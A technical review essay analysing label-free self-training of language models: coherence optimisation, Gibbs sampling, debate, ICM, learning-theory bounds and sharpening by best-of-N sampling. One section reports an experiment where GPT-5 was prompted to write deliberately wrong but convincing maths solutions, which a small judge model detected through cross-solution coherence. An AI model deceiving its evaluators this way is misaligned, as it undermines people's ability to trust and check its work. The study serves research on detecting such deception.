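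The best argument for the compression view is that the most compressible answers are often the correct ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of the text on some topic comes from careful writers, who are right about everything, and 60% comes from careless writers, who repeat a popular mistake on each question with probability 0.9, independently of their other answers. On any single question, the correct answer has a probability of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.46, so a model that picks the more probable answer to each question separately makes the popular mistake every time. Over ten questions, the fully correct set has a probability of about 0.40, while the set containing all ten mistakes has a probability of 0.60 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.21. The correct set is already slightly more probable with four questions.

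Careless writers are the majority, but no set of their mistaken answers is the most coherent, because their errors vary from one writer to the next. If they all made the same ten mistakes, that set of answers would have a probability of 0.60 and would be the most coherent. The compression view therefore depends on an empirical claim about human text, that correct answers occur together more reliably than any particular set of errors. Qiu and colleagues argue that pretraining already gives a low score to most sets of falsehoods that are coherent, because they conflict with so much other text. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth.

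### Why negated coherence is a length in bits

Arithmetic coding, a standard method of data compression, turns a probability into a number of binary digits. To encode a pair of sauces, it first divides the line from 0 to 1 according to the probabilities for burgers. Mayonnaise gets 0 to 0.30, mustard gets 0.30 to 0.65, and other sauces get the rest. It then divides each stretch according to the probabilities for fries, given the burger sauce. Mayonnaise for both gets the whole stretch from 0 to 0.30, because mayonnaise on burgers is always followed by mayonnaise on fries. Mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries gets 0.30 to 0.475. The width of each final stretch equals the probability of that pair.

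To transmit a policy, the sender only has to name a point inside its stretch as a binary fraction. The two-digit binary fraction 0.01, or one quarter, lies within the stretch for mayonnaise. No two-digit binary fraction lies between the decimals 0.30 and 0.475, but the three-digit binary fraction 0.011, or three-eighths, does. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and read off both answers.

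Any stretch of width p contains a binary fraction with −log₂ p digits, rounded up. The policy's coherence is log₂ p, so its description length is the negative of its coherence. This is 1.74 bits for mayonnaise and 2.51 bits for mustard with ketchup, which round up to the two and three digits above.

The number of bits saved grows with the number of questions. Labels chosen by coin toss for 2,560 true-or-false items take about 2,560 bits to transmit. If the model can give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the earlier ones, the whole set takes about 390 bits. The bits needed to store the model don't count, because the sender and receiver already have it. Pretraining therefore affects how well the answers compress, even without any task labels. A concept such as truth can take few bits to use even if explaining it from scratch would take a great deal of text.

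Qiu and colleagues stress that this is the length of all the answers together. Language models often give contradictory answers in different contexts, probably because different sources dominate different parts of the training text. Each answer may be likely on its own, but when the earlier answers are typical of one source, an answer typical of another takes extra bits to encode. A penalty on each answer separately would not count those extra bits.

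### Searching by Gibbs sampling

Scoring one policy is easy, but finding the best among all of them is hard. A model that always takes the likeliest next answer will choose mustard or another sauce for burgers and never reach mayonnaise for both. Qiu and colleagues propose Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical technique that revises one answer at a time:

1. Start with any complete set of answers, such as the model's zero-shot guesses.
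2. Pick a question at random and remove its answer.
3. Show the model all the other questions with their current answers, and read off the probability of each possible answer to the chosen question.
4. Raise each probability to the power β and rescale the results so that they add up to one.
5. Draw a new answer from these probabilities, then return to step 2.

β is the reciprocal of temperature. With β = 1, the sampler in the long run visits each policy in proportion to its prior probability. A higher β (a lower temperature) favours the more coherent policies, and in the limit only the most coherent remain. In the sauces example, mayonnaise for both comes up 30% of the time at β = 1, 79% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

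These are long-run figures, and the sampler may never reach them. Suppose it starts with mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. In the table above, ketchup on fries rules out mayonnaise on burgers, and mustard on burgers rules out mayonnaise on fries. Since the sampler changes only one answer at a time, it cannot reach mayonnaise for both. The convergence theorem excludes such cases by requiring that the sampler be able to leave any group of policies, so the original version of the example gives each mismatched pair a small probability.

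If that probability is 0.001, the sampler needs about 700 steps on average to get from mustard with ketchup to mayonnaise for both at β = 1. At β = 5 it needs more than 600 billion, because raising probabilities to the fifth power makes the unlikely intermediate step far less likely. The mixing time is the number of steps before the starting point stops mattering. The sampler needs a high β to concentrate on the most coherent policy, but a high β can also make the mixing time impractically long.

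This kind of search finds a policy that is hard to improve by changing one answer, but that policy may not be the best overall. Wen and colleagues had the same problem with ICM, whose search often got stuck when they labelled every item at the start.

Finetuning would require a lot of compute, because each step would mean training a separate model on all the answers but one. Qiu and colleagues suggest a variant that needs less. In each round, researchers train the original model on a random portion of the current answers, then use the finetuned model to replace the rest at once. The model generates each new answer in a round without using the other new ones, so this only approximates Gibbs sampling. The approximation improves as the training portion grows and fewer answers change together.

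### Debate as Gibbs sampling with two questions

In their abstract, Qiu and colleagues describe debate, bootstrapping and ICM as special cases of coherence optimisation. In their revised conclusion, they call only debate an exact instance, and describe the other two as close relatives. The details support a looser connection in all three cases.

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for and against a proposition P. The formal version treats this as a dataset of two questions, "Why is P correct?" and "Why is P incorrect?", and each side's argument is the answer to one of them. If the debaters take turns rewriting their arguments in response to the other's latest, the process is Gibbs sampling with two questions. In the long run, it favours pairs of arguments in which each side has anticipated the other's argument.

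The algorithm in the paper's appendix has both debaters move at once, each responding to the other's argument from the previous round. Qiu and colleagues say this change doesn't affect their convergence proof, but simultaneous moves can prevent convergence to the joint distribution.

In the sauce example, the two answers never match if we start with mayonnaise on burgers and ketchup on fries and update both together. In the first round, the burger answer changes to mustard or another sauce because the fries answer was ketchup, while the fries answer changes to mayonnaise because the burger answer was mayonnaise. In the next round, the burger answer changes back to mayonnaise and the fries answer changes back to ketchup or another sauce, so the mismatch repeats.

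A simultaneous debate consists of two separate conversations. One starts with the proponent's opening, the opponent replies in the next round, and the proponent replies to that in the round after. The other starts with the opponent's opening and alternates in the same way. Two arguments from the same round belong to different conversations, so in the long run they are statistically independent. In the sauces example with small probabilities for mismatched pairs, mayonnaise for both would come up about 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% of the time at β = 1, instead of 30%.

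This flaw is easy to fix. The debaters can take turns, or the analysis can pair each argument with its reply instead of with the other argument from the same round.

A more serious gap is that the formal model has no judge. In the debate procedure that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two sides try to convince a judge, who decides the winner. The formal model produces an argument for P and an argument against P, but doesn't decide whether P is true. It also scores each argument by how predictable it is given the other side's argument, which is a different aim from winning. Coherence may help explain why the arguments improve over several rounds, but the accuracy of the final decision depends on the judge.

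### Bootstrapping as an approximation

Bootstrapping uses a model's earlier predictions as examples for its later ones. In the simple version that Qiu and colleagues analyse, the model answers each question once, in random order, with all its earlier answers in the prompt.

At β = 1, this gives the same distribution that Gibbs sampling reaches in the long run. The model draws each answer according to its probability given the earlier ones, and the product of those probabilities is the probability of the whole policy. But at β = 1 both procedures only draw policies from the prior, including incoherent ones, and don't optimise anything.

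At higher β, the two can move in opposite directions. The table below shows the probability of mayonnaise for both when bootstrapping starts with the burger question.

| β | Gibbs sampling, long run | Simple bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 42% | 27% |
| 5 | 79% | 19% |
| 10 | 98% | 10% |

Bootstrapping has to choose the burger sauce before considering the fries. Raising β makes it more likely to choose one of the sauces that have probability 0.35, and that choice rules out the more coherent pair. A Gibbs sampler can revisit the choice of burger sauce later.

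Qiu and colleagues show that the difference between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to |β − 1| as β approaches 1, and they acknowledge that bootstrapping may fail at low temperatures. They assume in their proof that, after enough randomly chosen questions, the model's prediction for the next one approaches a fixed distribution regardless of the earlier answers. This assumption keeps the difference from growing with the number of questions.

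This assumption fits badly with the rest of the account. Coherence is useful because a model's predictions depend on which answers it has seen, but a model that satisfied the assumption would eventually make the same predictions after many correct examples as after many wrong ones. The approximation near β = 1 holds without the assumption for a small, fixed set of questions, but label-free methods usually work with hundreds or thousands.

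Many practical methods, including Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised in-context learning, go over the questions more than once. This makes them more like Gibbs sampling, because later rounds can correct early mistakes.

### ICM and the pseudo-likelihood

ICM's mutual predictability differs from coherence only in that the model predicts each answer from all the others, not just the earlier ones. Statisticians call the product of such leave-one-out probabilities a pseudo-likelihood. Researchers in statistical physics and other fields use it in place of a joint probability that would take too long to compute. With language models, though, the joint probability is faster to compute, because a model can score a whole sequence of answers in one pass, while mutual predictability needs a separate prompt for every answer. Qiu and colleagues say this extra computation is why ICM is limited to tasks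 with few possible answers.

They argue that on large datasets the two scores should favour nearly the same policies, because once a model has seen many answers, a few more hardly change its next prediction. That is reasonable for questions late in the sequence, but the first few answers are harder to predict because the model can't yet infer the rule they follow. Coherence includes the extra loss on these early answers, while mutual predictability leaves almost all of it out, since the model predicts each answer from all the others, which are enough to infer the rule.

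A change to the sauces example shows how much this can matter. Suppose mayonnaise for both has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.30, and the other four pairs share the remaining 0.99 equally.

| Prior | Policy | Probability | Coherence | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mayonnaise for both | 0.30 | −1.74 | 0 |
| Original | Mustard with ketchup | 0.175 | −2.51 | −2 |
| Changed | Mayonnaise for both | 0.01 | −6.64 | 0 |
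| Changed | Mustard with ketchup | 0.2475 | −2.01 | −2 |

Under the changed prior, mustard with ketchup is far more coherent. Mayonnaise for both still has the best possible mutual predictability, because each mayonnaise answer makes the other certain. The score doesn't depend on how rarely anyone chooses mayonnaise.

For the same reason, labelling every item True scores well on mutual predictability. As another example with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 true-or-false items. The rule "label the true claims True" has a prior probability of one half, and the rule "label everything True" has a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Once the rule is clear, the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 under the truth rule and 0.999 under the constant rule.

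| Labels | Bits to choose the rule | Bits for the labels, given the rule | Coherence | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 7.4 | −8.4 | −7.4 |
| All True | 20 | 0.1 | −20.1 | −0.1 |

Coherence favours the correct labels by almost 12 bits, but mutual predictability favours the constant labels because it leaves out the 20 bits needed to choose such an odd rule. Wen and colleagues therefore had to add a consistency check.

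Coherence alone gives only limited protection against constant labels. The penalty for choosing a rule applies once, while the uncertainty about individual labels adds up across items. With these numbers, the constant labels become the more coherent set beyond about 260 items, and ICM's datasets had more than 2,000. This fits the drift towards uniform answers in the unsupervised finetuning of Gadetsky and colleagues, whose score also conditions only on earlier answers. Both their method and ICM need an added term, unrelated to compression, to rule out the most compressible answers.

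ICM's search is more closely linked to coherence than its score is. When ICM gives an item the label the model rates most probable given all the others, it takes a Gibbs step with β set to infinity. If the chain rule holds, this step can never lower the coherence of the set. But ICM then accepts or rejects the change by comparing scores based on mutual predictability, so it can reject a label that made the set more coherent.

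## What has been proved about the compression view

Coherent answers take few bits to describe, but answers with a short description can still be wrong. Qiu and colleagues connect description length to correctness using statistical learning theory, the study of when a pattern that fits a sample also holds beyond it. Their theorems apply to semi-supervised learning, where the learner has correct labels for some questions and none for the rest.

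### Structural risk minimization

Suppose a learner has correct labels for 100 of 2,560 true-or-false questions. Then 2^2460 policies fit all 100 labels, one for each possible combination of answers to the other 2,460 questions. Empirical risk minimization, which chooses a policy only for its fit to the labels, therefore gives no guidance on those questions.

Structural risk minimization adds a penalty for complexity. The learner chooses the policy with the highest value of

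training accuracy − penalty

where training accuracy is the share of labelled questions that the policy gets right. Qiu and colleagues measure complexity by description length under a prior:

penalty = √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

L is the policy's description length in bits, N is the number of labels, and δ is the small probability that the guarantee below fails. The constant log₂ e is about 1.44.

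Suppose a learner has 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05. One policy fits every label but takes 2,400 bits to describe, while another fits 95% of the labels and takes 400 bits. Subtracting their penalties of 0.49 and 0.20 gives scores of 0.51 and 0.75, so the learner should choose the simpler policy despite its errors. The penalties shrink as the number of labels grows. With a million labels they are 0.05 and 0.02, and the more complex policy scores higher.

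### A bound for every policy at once

Theorem 5.2, the uniform convergence bound, justifies this penalty. Fix one set of correct answers, and let the learner draw N questions at random from the whole set, with repeats allowed, and see their labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy then satisfies

|true accuracy − training accuracy| ≤ penalty

where true accuracy covers the whole set of questions. Because the bound holds for all policies simultaneously, the learner can look at the labels before choosing one.

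The main text of the paper subtracts log₂(1/δ), but the appendix adds it. The minus sign must be a misprint, because it would make the bound tighter as the required confidence increased.

Qiu and colleagues only sketch the proof, but a standard argument establishes a slightly stronger bound. For a single policy chosen in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that accuracy on a random sample differs much from overall accuracy. Among an enormous number of policies, some will fit the sample by luck, so the argument divides the permitted failure probability δ among the policies in proportion to their prior probabilities. The more probable a policy is under the prior, the larger its share and the tighter its bound. The shares add up to δ because the prior probabilities add up to one.

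Language models satisfy the chain rule only approximately, but this argument does not depend on it, because the model's predictions always define probabilities that add up to one if the learner fixes the order of the questions beforehand. The prior must still be independent of the labelled sample. Qiu and colleagues also recommend training the prior on the labelled samples, but the bound does not cover a learner who then uses the same samples to measure training accuracy.

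The bound also limits only the difference between accuracy on the sample and accuracy overall, so a policy can satisfy it and still produce useless labels. For example, labelling every claim True takes few bits, and if half of the claims are true, this policy will score about 50% on the sample and exactly 50% overall.

### The guarantee in numbers

Proposition 5.4 goes further and gives a minimum level of accuracy. Let L* be the description length of the fully correct set of answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that structural risk minimization selects has

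true accuracy ≥ 1 − √[(4L* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N]

The fully correct policy is always a candidate and has 100% training accuracy. If the learner prefers another policy, that policy must fit the labels well and have a penalty no larger than the correct policy's.

As a hypothetical example, suppose there are 2,560 yes-or-no questions and the prior encodes the correct answers at an average of 0.3 bits each, about what a model achieves by giving every correct answer a probability of 0.81. L* is then 768 bits. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is below zero until the learner has about 3,100 labelled samples. It reaches 50%, the accuracy of coin tosses, at about 12,300 samples and 90% at about 308,000.

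The whole set contains only 2,560 questions, so 3,100 random draws would cover about 70% of them. The proposition guarantees nothing at that point, but a learner who copied those labels and tossed a coin for the rest would average about 85% accuracy. After 308,000 draws, the learner would have seen each question about 120 times.

Part of the weakness comes from the proof, which subtracts the penalty twice when once is enough. Subtracting it once cuts the number of labels needed to a quarter. A textbook bound for policies that fit every label is tighter still, because it shrinks in proportion to 1/N instead of 1/√N.

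| Bound | Labels before it guarantees anything | Labels for 50% | Labels for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 5.4 | 3,100 | 12,300 | 308,000 |
| The same with one penalty | 770 | 3,100 | 77,000 |
| Textbook bound for a perfect fit | 540 | 1,100 | 5,400 |

Even the textbook bound requires twice as many labels as questions to guarantee 90%. A larger set of questions would not help, because L* grows with it. At 0.3 bits per answer, Proposition 5.4 guarantees nothing until there are about 1.2 labels per question.

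Actual performance is often far better than worst-case bounds, so these numbers are not evidence that coherence fails in practice. The proposition does support the qualitative claim that the learner needs fewer labels when the correct answers take fewer bits under the prior. It cannot explain why ICM does so well on TruthfulQA with no labels.

### Which prior gives the best guarantee

Theorem 5.5 concerns the choice of prior. Let P be the prior and Q any probability distribution over policies. For very small δ, and leaving out a correction that vanishes as δ shrinks, the guarantee is

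true accuracy ≥ A(Q) − √[2 log₂(1/δ) / N] − √[2 / (N log₂(1/δ))] · (H(Q) + KL(Q‖P))

A(Q) is the average accuracy of policies drawn from Q. The entropy H(Q) is the average number of bits per policy that the best possible code for Q needs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average number of extra bits needed if the code is based on P instead. Their sum is the average description length under P, so both terms weaken the guarantee.

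Qiu and colleagues print the last bracket with the opposite sign on the entropy, so their theorem adds H(Q) to the guaranteed accuracy. Their appendix correctly derives the average log probability as −H(Q) − KL(Q‖P), then drops the first minus sign in the next line. The printed guarantee is therefore too high, but the conclusion about priors still holds. H(Q) doesn't depend on P, so the best prior minimises KL(Q‖P) whichever sign the entropy has.

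To apply the theorem, Qiu and colleagues let Q be the distribution that generates the correct answers. The best prior is then the closest available approximation to Q, which they assume is the pretrained model for language tasks. But pretraining brings a model closer to the distribution of human text, which approximates Q well only where people mostly write correct things.

The theorem also applies only when log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the average description length, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. For an average of 768 bits, δ would have to be far below 2⁻⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁻²³¹. If log₂(1/δ) were ten times the description length, or 7,680, the part of the penalty that is the same for every prior would exceed 100% until the learner had more than 15,000 labels. The part that depends on the prior would be only a tenth as large.

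It is possible to do without it. The square root of an average is never smaller than the average of the square roots, which gives a slightly looser guarantee for any δ:

true accuracy ≥ A(Q) − √{(2/N) · [log₂(e/δ) + 2H(Q) + 2KL(Q‖P)]}

The same prior maximises this version. If only one set of answers can be correct, H(Q) is zero, KL(Q‖P) equals L*, and the formula becomes Proposition 5.4. The optimality claim then means that the best guarantee comes from the prior that gives the correct answers the highest probability. That is true, but it doesn't show that pretrained models give correct answers a high probability.

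In their appendix, Qiu and colleagues propose a condition for a prior that is only partly truthful. The correct answers must take fewer bits to encode than an average policy drawn from the prior, but the correct answer to each question need not be the most likely one. This condition does not guarantee success either, because many wrong policies could still take fewer bits than the correct one.

### How the claims changed

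In the first version of their paper, from January 2026, Qiu and colleagues make stronger claims than their proofs support. In the abstract, they call coherence optimisation "optimal for semi-supervised learning" among description-length methods when the prior comes from a pretrained model.

In the revised conclusion, Qiu and colleagues claim only that coherence regularisation with a pretrained prior optimises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. The method with the best lower bound does not necessarily have the best accuracy, since another method might do better on typical tasks with a worse guarantee or no known guarantee.

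The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which does not require a large practical advance. According to its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, editors ask whether claims have "accurate, convincing and clear evidence" and whether some readers would be interested. Publication is therefore a reason to take the narrower claims seriously, but it doesn't establish that coherence is better than its rivals.

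No experiment in the paper compares coherence with another regulariser, and Qiu and colleagues state that they have not shown empirically that it is optimal. As the most important next step, they suggest comparing it on a common task, with equal computing budgets, against penalties on the entropy of each output, on distance from a reference model, and on inconsistency between versions of the same input.

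### Replacing the missing labels

All three results need labelled samples, and ICM has none for the task it is learning. With N = 0, the penalty is infinite, so the bounds guarantee nothing. ICM and joint inference also maximise a score based on the model's predictions alone, with no term for training accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that the text a model learned from in pretraining can take the place of the labelled samples.

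Part of the argument is an identity. Let A be the model's answers to the unlabelled questions and B the data from pretraining. For a reasoner who obeys the chain rule,

log p(A | B) + log p(B) = log p(A) + log p(B | A)

where p describes the model before any training. B is fixed, so making A as probable as possible after pretraining means maximising the sum on the right. The best answers are those that are simple in themselves and also make the pretraining data easier to predict. The sum resembles structural risk minimization, with log p(A) as the penalty for complexity and log p(B | A) as the measure of fit.

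The identity holds only as far as the chain rule does, and this is a difficult case for it because the two kinds of data come in separate blocks. The identity equates pretraining followed by the task with the task followed by pretraining, but a network that learned a few thousand benchmark answers first might retain little of them after trillions of tokens of other text.

The resemblance to structural risk minimization is also incomplete. The identity measures fit by log probability, while the theorems use the share of correct labels. Description length enters the identity directly, but it is under a square root in the penalty. Conjecture 5.9 is that the two procedures nevertheless become equivalent on large datasets if the number of unlabelled questions is right:

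n ≈ ¼ · (b² / a) · (1 / e²) · m

Here n is the number of unlabelled questions and m is the number of labelled samples. The average description length is a bits per unlabelled answer and b bits per labelled one, and e is the error rate on the labelled samples. Both b and e are for a model that has learned only from the answers to the unlabelled questions. With one bit per answer in both sets, n would be four times m at an error rate of 25% and 25 times m at an error rate of 10%.

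Qiu and colleagues give what they call a heuristic argument for the conjecture. They assume that log probability rises linearly with accuracy, based on the typical course of training losses. They also assume that each further gain in fit to the labelled samples takes more bits than the last. Changing n alters the weight of description length relative to fit, and they choose n so that the same policy satisfies the condition for a maximum in both procedures.

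This condition means only that the score has zero slope at that policy. The slope is also zero at a minimum, and the curvature of the square-root penalty makes a minimum possible. Proving that the score is at a maximum there would require a further assumption about how fit and simplicity trade off.

Applying the formula is harder still, because nobody knows how to count m for a pretrained model. The theorems require correctly labelled questions drawn at random from the same set as the unlabelled ones. Web text is not a random sample of TruthfulQA questions, and it contains the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests. Qiu and colleagues expect the effective number of labelled samples to be large, but suggest that a narrow topic could have more unlabelled questions than relevant pretraining samples. Optimising coherence could then seriously reduce accuracy. They propose finding the best n by trial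 and error, but that requires measuring accuracy, which requires labels.

A separate theory avoids labels by defining coherence differently. In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) call a model coherent if its outputs stay consistent under changes to the input that preserve the task, such as rewording a question. Their procedure makes the model consistent while changing its behaviour as little as possible. Under this definition, a model that repeats the same misconception in every wording is already coherent. Coherence as Qiu and colleagues define it also depends on how well answers to different questions fit together, so results about one kind of coherence do not automatically apply to the other.

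### Experiments on school mathematics

Qiu and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary. The most direct one tested whether raising coherence raises accuracy on GSM8K, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta with about one billion parameters. The model learned only from worked solutions in its prompt.

In each run, the model first answered 100 questions. In each of the next 40 rounds, it kept a random share of its current answers as worked examples and answered the remaining questions again. This is the variant of Gibbs sampling that uses less compute and replaces many answers at once. Qiu and colleagues did 100 runs for each of four share sizes, with new questions in every run.

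When the model kept a quarter of its answers, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. Taking the best of 40 noisy results also exaggerates what the method can do reliably.

The accuracy on these 100 questions does not show whether the solutions help with new ones, so Qiu and colleagues reran the experiment with 200 added questions that never appeared among the worked examples. Accuracy on the added questions rose from about 30% to about 40%.

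| Share of answers kept | First experiment, round 40 | First experiment, best round | Rerun, round 40 | Rerun, held-out questions, round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35.6% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 38.1% |
| 45% | 33.6% | 41.6% | 45.1% | 40.2% |
| 65% | 31.9% | 38.4% | 42.5% | 39.7% |
| 85% | 27.7% | 34.6% | 40.4% | 40.0% |

The held-out gain is good evidence that several rounds of revision can turn the model's own solutions into better examples, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from coherence. Meta reports 44.4% on GSM8K for the same model with a different prompt, so the procedure may mostly make up for a poor starting prompt. The experiment also does not compare these examples with correct worked solutions, so it cannot show whether the method matches supervision.

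The figures for the original 100 questions differ between the two experiments, although Qiu and colleagues describe the setups as the same. With a quarter of the answers kept, the figure at round 40 was 35.6% in one and 44.9% in the other. In the rerun, the held-out questions also started seven points above the original ones, which makes the gains on the two sets hard to compare.

In theory, keeping more answers should approximate Gibbs sampling better, but in the first experiment it produced smaller gains. This may be because the model revises each answer fewer times. Over 40 rounds, a model that keeps 25% of its answers redoes each one about 30 times, while one that keeps 85% redoes each about six times. The share of answers kept made little difference on the held-out questions.

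In preliminary runs of the procedure, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow range, and results varied widely between runs. Qiu and colleagues made collapse less common by generating about half of the new answers with the model's original answers as examples. They suspect that the sampler had been finding answers with high coherence but low accuracy. If so, coherence alone was not enough here, as in ICM and joint inference.

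### Coherence as a sign of honesty

Another experiment tested whether a weak model could use coherence to recognise honest work by a much stronger one. GPT-5 wrote solutions to groups of about five related problems from HARDMath, a collection of difficult applied mathematics problems. It solved some groups honestly, and for others it was told to write incorrect but convincing solutions. The judge was Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

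When the judge scored each solution separately by its log probability, the deceptive solutions came out higher. Qiu and colleagues then calculated

log p(all solutions in the group) − Σ log p(each solution alone)

which measures how much the solutions help the judge to predict one another. On this measure the honest solutions scored higher. The explanation Qiu and colleagues offer is that a deceptive argument has to avoid statements that would expose it, and related solutions make the omissions stand out.

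The result suggests that comparing answers can reveal something a weak judge misses when it reads them one at a time. But the successful measure subtracts another term from coherence, and the deceptive solutions scored higher on that term. Their total coherence could therefore have been higher or lower than that of the honest solutions, so a search for the most coherent answers would not necessarily have chosen the honest ones.

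The baseline is also an unusual form of judging, because it uses log probability, which measures how expected a text is, whereas evaluators more often ask the judge for a verdict. Qiu and colleagues add that they produced the deception by prompting, so the measure might not detect deception that arises naturally or through training against a detector.

### Comparing priors

Qiu and colleagues tested which prior works best by comparing three types of Qwen3 model in several sizes: base models, chat models trained further on human preferences, and reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They used each model as a prior to measure the coherence of answers that eight other models gave to open-ended research questions.

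Qiu and colleagues then measured how closely coherence tracked the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote between answers from anonymous models. Small priors of all three types performed similarly. As the priors grew, agreement with the ratings improved most when the prior was a base model, less when it was a reasoning model and least when it was a chat model.

This order is consistent with Theorem 5.5 if preference training moves a model away from the distribution of correct answers. But nobody measured that distance, so the experiment could not have contradicted the theorem. The evidence has two other limits. LMArena ratings measure what people prefer, which is only loosely related to truth, and a correlation across eight models is imprecise.

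### Style as well as content

A further experiment shows that coherence can change the style of answers as well as their content. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional prompts, such as a message from someone who had just lost their job, over 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling. The emotional answers changed little, while the scientific ones gradually took on their style. By the end, one answer described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

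A single style makes the answers easier to predict from one another, so the change is what we would expect from the theory. The change does not make the science more accurate. Qiu and colleagues describe the example as lightly cherry-picked, and two other setups gave similar but less consistent results.

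## Second view: self-training sharpens a model that judges better than it answers

The sharpening view, which Huang and colleagues set out in December 2024, considers one question at a time, whereas coherence measures how well the answers to many questions fit together. A language model spreads its probability over many possible responses, and a random sample is often mediocre. If the model gives its best responses higher probabilities than its bad ones, searching for likely responses will improve its answers without outside information. Training the model on the responses this search finds then makes them easy to produce.

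### Scoring is cheap and searching is hard

A self-reward is any score that a model can compute for its own responses. For example, a researcher can ask the model for a grade, or count how many of its other responses reach the same answer. The theorems use the simplest choice, the log probability of the whole response:

r(y | x) = log π₀(y | x)

where x is the question, y is the response and π₀ is the model before self-training.

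Computing this score takes one pass through the model. Finding the response with the highest score is much harder, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, can miss the most likely response, as it did in the sauces example, where it never reached mayonnaise for both.

Huang and colleagues prove that the search is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm can always do it quickly. They construct an artificial model whose responses divide the nodes of a network into two groups. The model assigns each node by coin toss, then adds two tokens whose probabilities depend on how many links run between the groups. Sampling and scoring a response are both easy. But the likeliest response gives the division with the most links between the groups, and finding that division is a standard NP-hard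 problem. The proof does not imply that the search is hard for ordinary questions.

### Two ways to sharpen a model

A sharpened model gives nearly all of its probability to the likeliest response under π₀, for nearly every question. If y*(x) is that response, a model π is (ε, δ)-sharpened when

π(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for at least a share 1 − ε of the questions. A δ just under one half is enough in practice. If a response has a probability above one half, each of its tokens also has a probability above one half given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding finds the whole response.

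One way to train such a model is to finetune it on its own best responses:

1. Draw N responses to each question from π₀.
2. Keep the response with the highest self-reward. This is best-of-N sampling.
3. Finetune the model on the responses kept, by maximising Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The other way is reinforcement learning with the self-reward in place of a human or automatic grade. Training maximises

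average of r(y | x) − λ · KL(π‖π₀)

where the average is over the new model's responses, and the Kullback–Leibler term penalises movement away from the original model. With log probability as the reward, the exact solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + 1/λ)

A λ of one third therefore raises every response's probability to the fourth power, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. As λ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely response approaches one.

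### Coverage

Best-of-N sampling can only choose among the responses it draws. If the most likely response has probability p, the chance that it appears among N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A 95% chance requires 14 samples when p is 0.2 and about 3,000 when p is 0.001.

The coverage coefficient extends this to a set of questions:

C = average of 1 / π₀(y*(x) | x)

A low C means good coverage. The hardest questions dominate the average. For example, if the most likely response has probability 0.2 on half of the questions and 0.001 on the other half, C is about 500.

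For finetuning on best-of-N responses, Huang and colleagues prove that the total number of samples needed is at most of the order of

C · log(|Π|/ρ) · log(1/δ) / (δ · ε²)

where |Π| is the number of models that training can choose between, and ρ is the probability that the guarantee fails. Halving the share of questions that may go wrong quadruples the number of samples. The theorem also assumes that one of the available models can reproduce the best-of-N responses. That is a real restriction, because even a simple kind of model may be unable to represent its own sharpened version.

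A companion theorem gives a lower bound. For some sets of models, any method that draws a fixed number of responses per question and scores them needs at least of the order of

C · log|Π| / ε²

samples, up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-N finetuning is therefore close to the best possible in the worst case.

Varying the number of samples from question to question improves the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε. The sampler stops once it has drawn about ln(2/δ)/p responses, where p is the highest probability seen so far. With δ = 0.1, it can stop after 15 samples if the most probable response so far has probability 0.2. Easy questions then no longer get as many samples as hard ones.

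### When exploration helps

Reinforcement learning on pairs of responses drawn from π₀ also depends on coverage. It further requires the most likely response to be more likely than every other by some fixed margin, because nearly equal rewards are hard to distinguish during training.

The number of samples no longer depends on C if the algorithm explores, using a bonus for trying responses that the original model rarely gives. It depends instead on how much the reward of one response reveals about the rewards of others. If a model's log probability is, up to rescaling, a linear function of d known features, this number grows only polynomially with d, while best-of-N finetuning can need exponentially many samples.

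Huang and colleagues call this example stylised. Anyone who knew the parameters of such a model could sharpen it directly by scaling them up. Nobody has shown that large language models have enough structure of this kind for exploration to replace coverage.

### Whether likelier responses are more often correct

These theorems concern how to find the most likely response, and don't imply that it is correct. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its correctness is a "tacit assumption", which they support with experiments.

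They tested seven models, most of them chat models, on six sets of questions in mathematics, logic and science. Choosing the likeliest of 50 responses beat a single random sample for every model on every set. Greedy decoding is a harder baseline to beat, because it already favours likely text. Best-of-50 beat it for each model on at least one set, and on each set for at least one model. Most of the gain came within the first 10 or 20 samples.

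In some cases accuracy fell as N grew. Llama 3.2 3B performed poorly on some tasks, and its log probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. With GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, the method chose short responses that skipped the reasoning, because longer responses contain more tokens and so tend to have a lower total probability. Dividing the log probability by the length, or taking a majority vote, generally worked better than using the raw score.

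Huang and colleagues also compared the log probabilities of correct and incorrect responses for four combinations of model and dataset. Correct responses tended to be more probable, with a possible exception for ProntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic questions. This comparison pools all the questions, so part of the difference may be because easy questions produce responses that are both more probable and more often correct. Best-of-50 is a better test because it compares responses to the same question.

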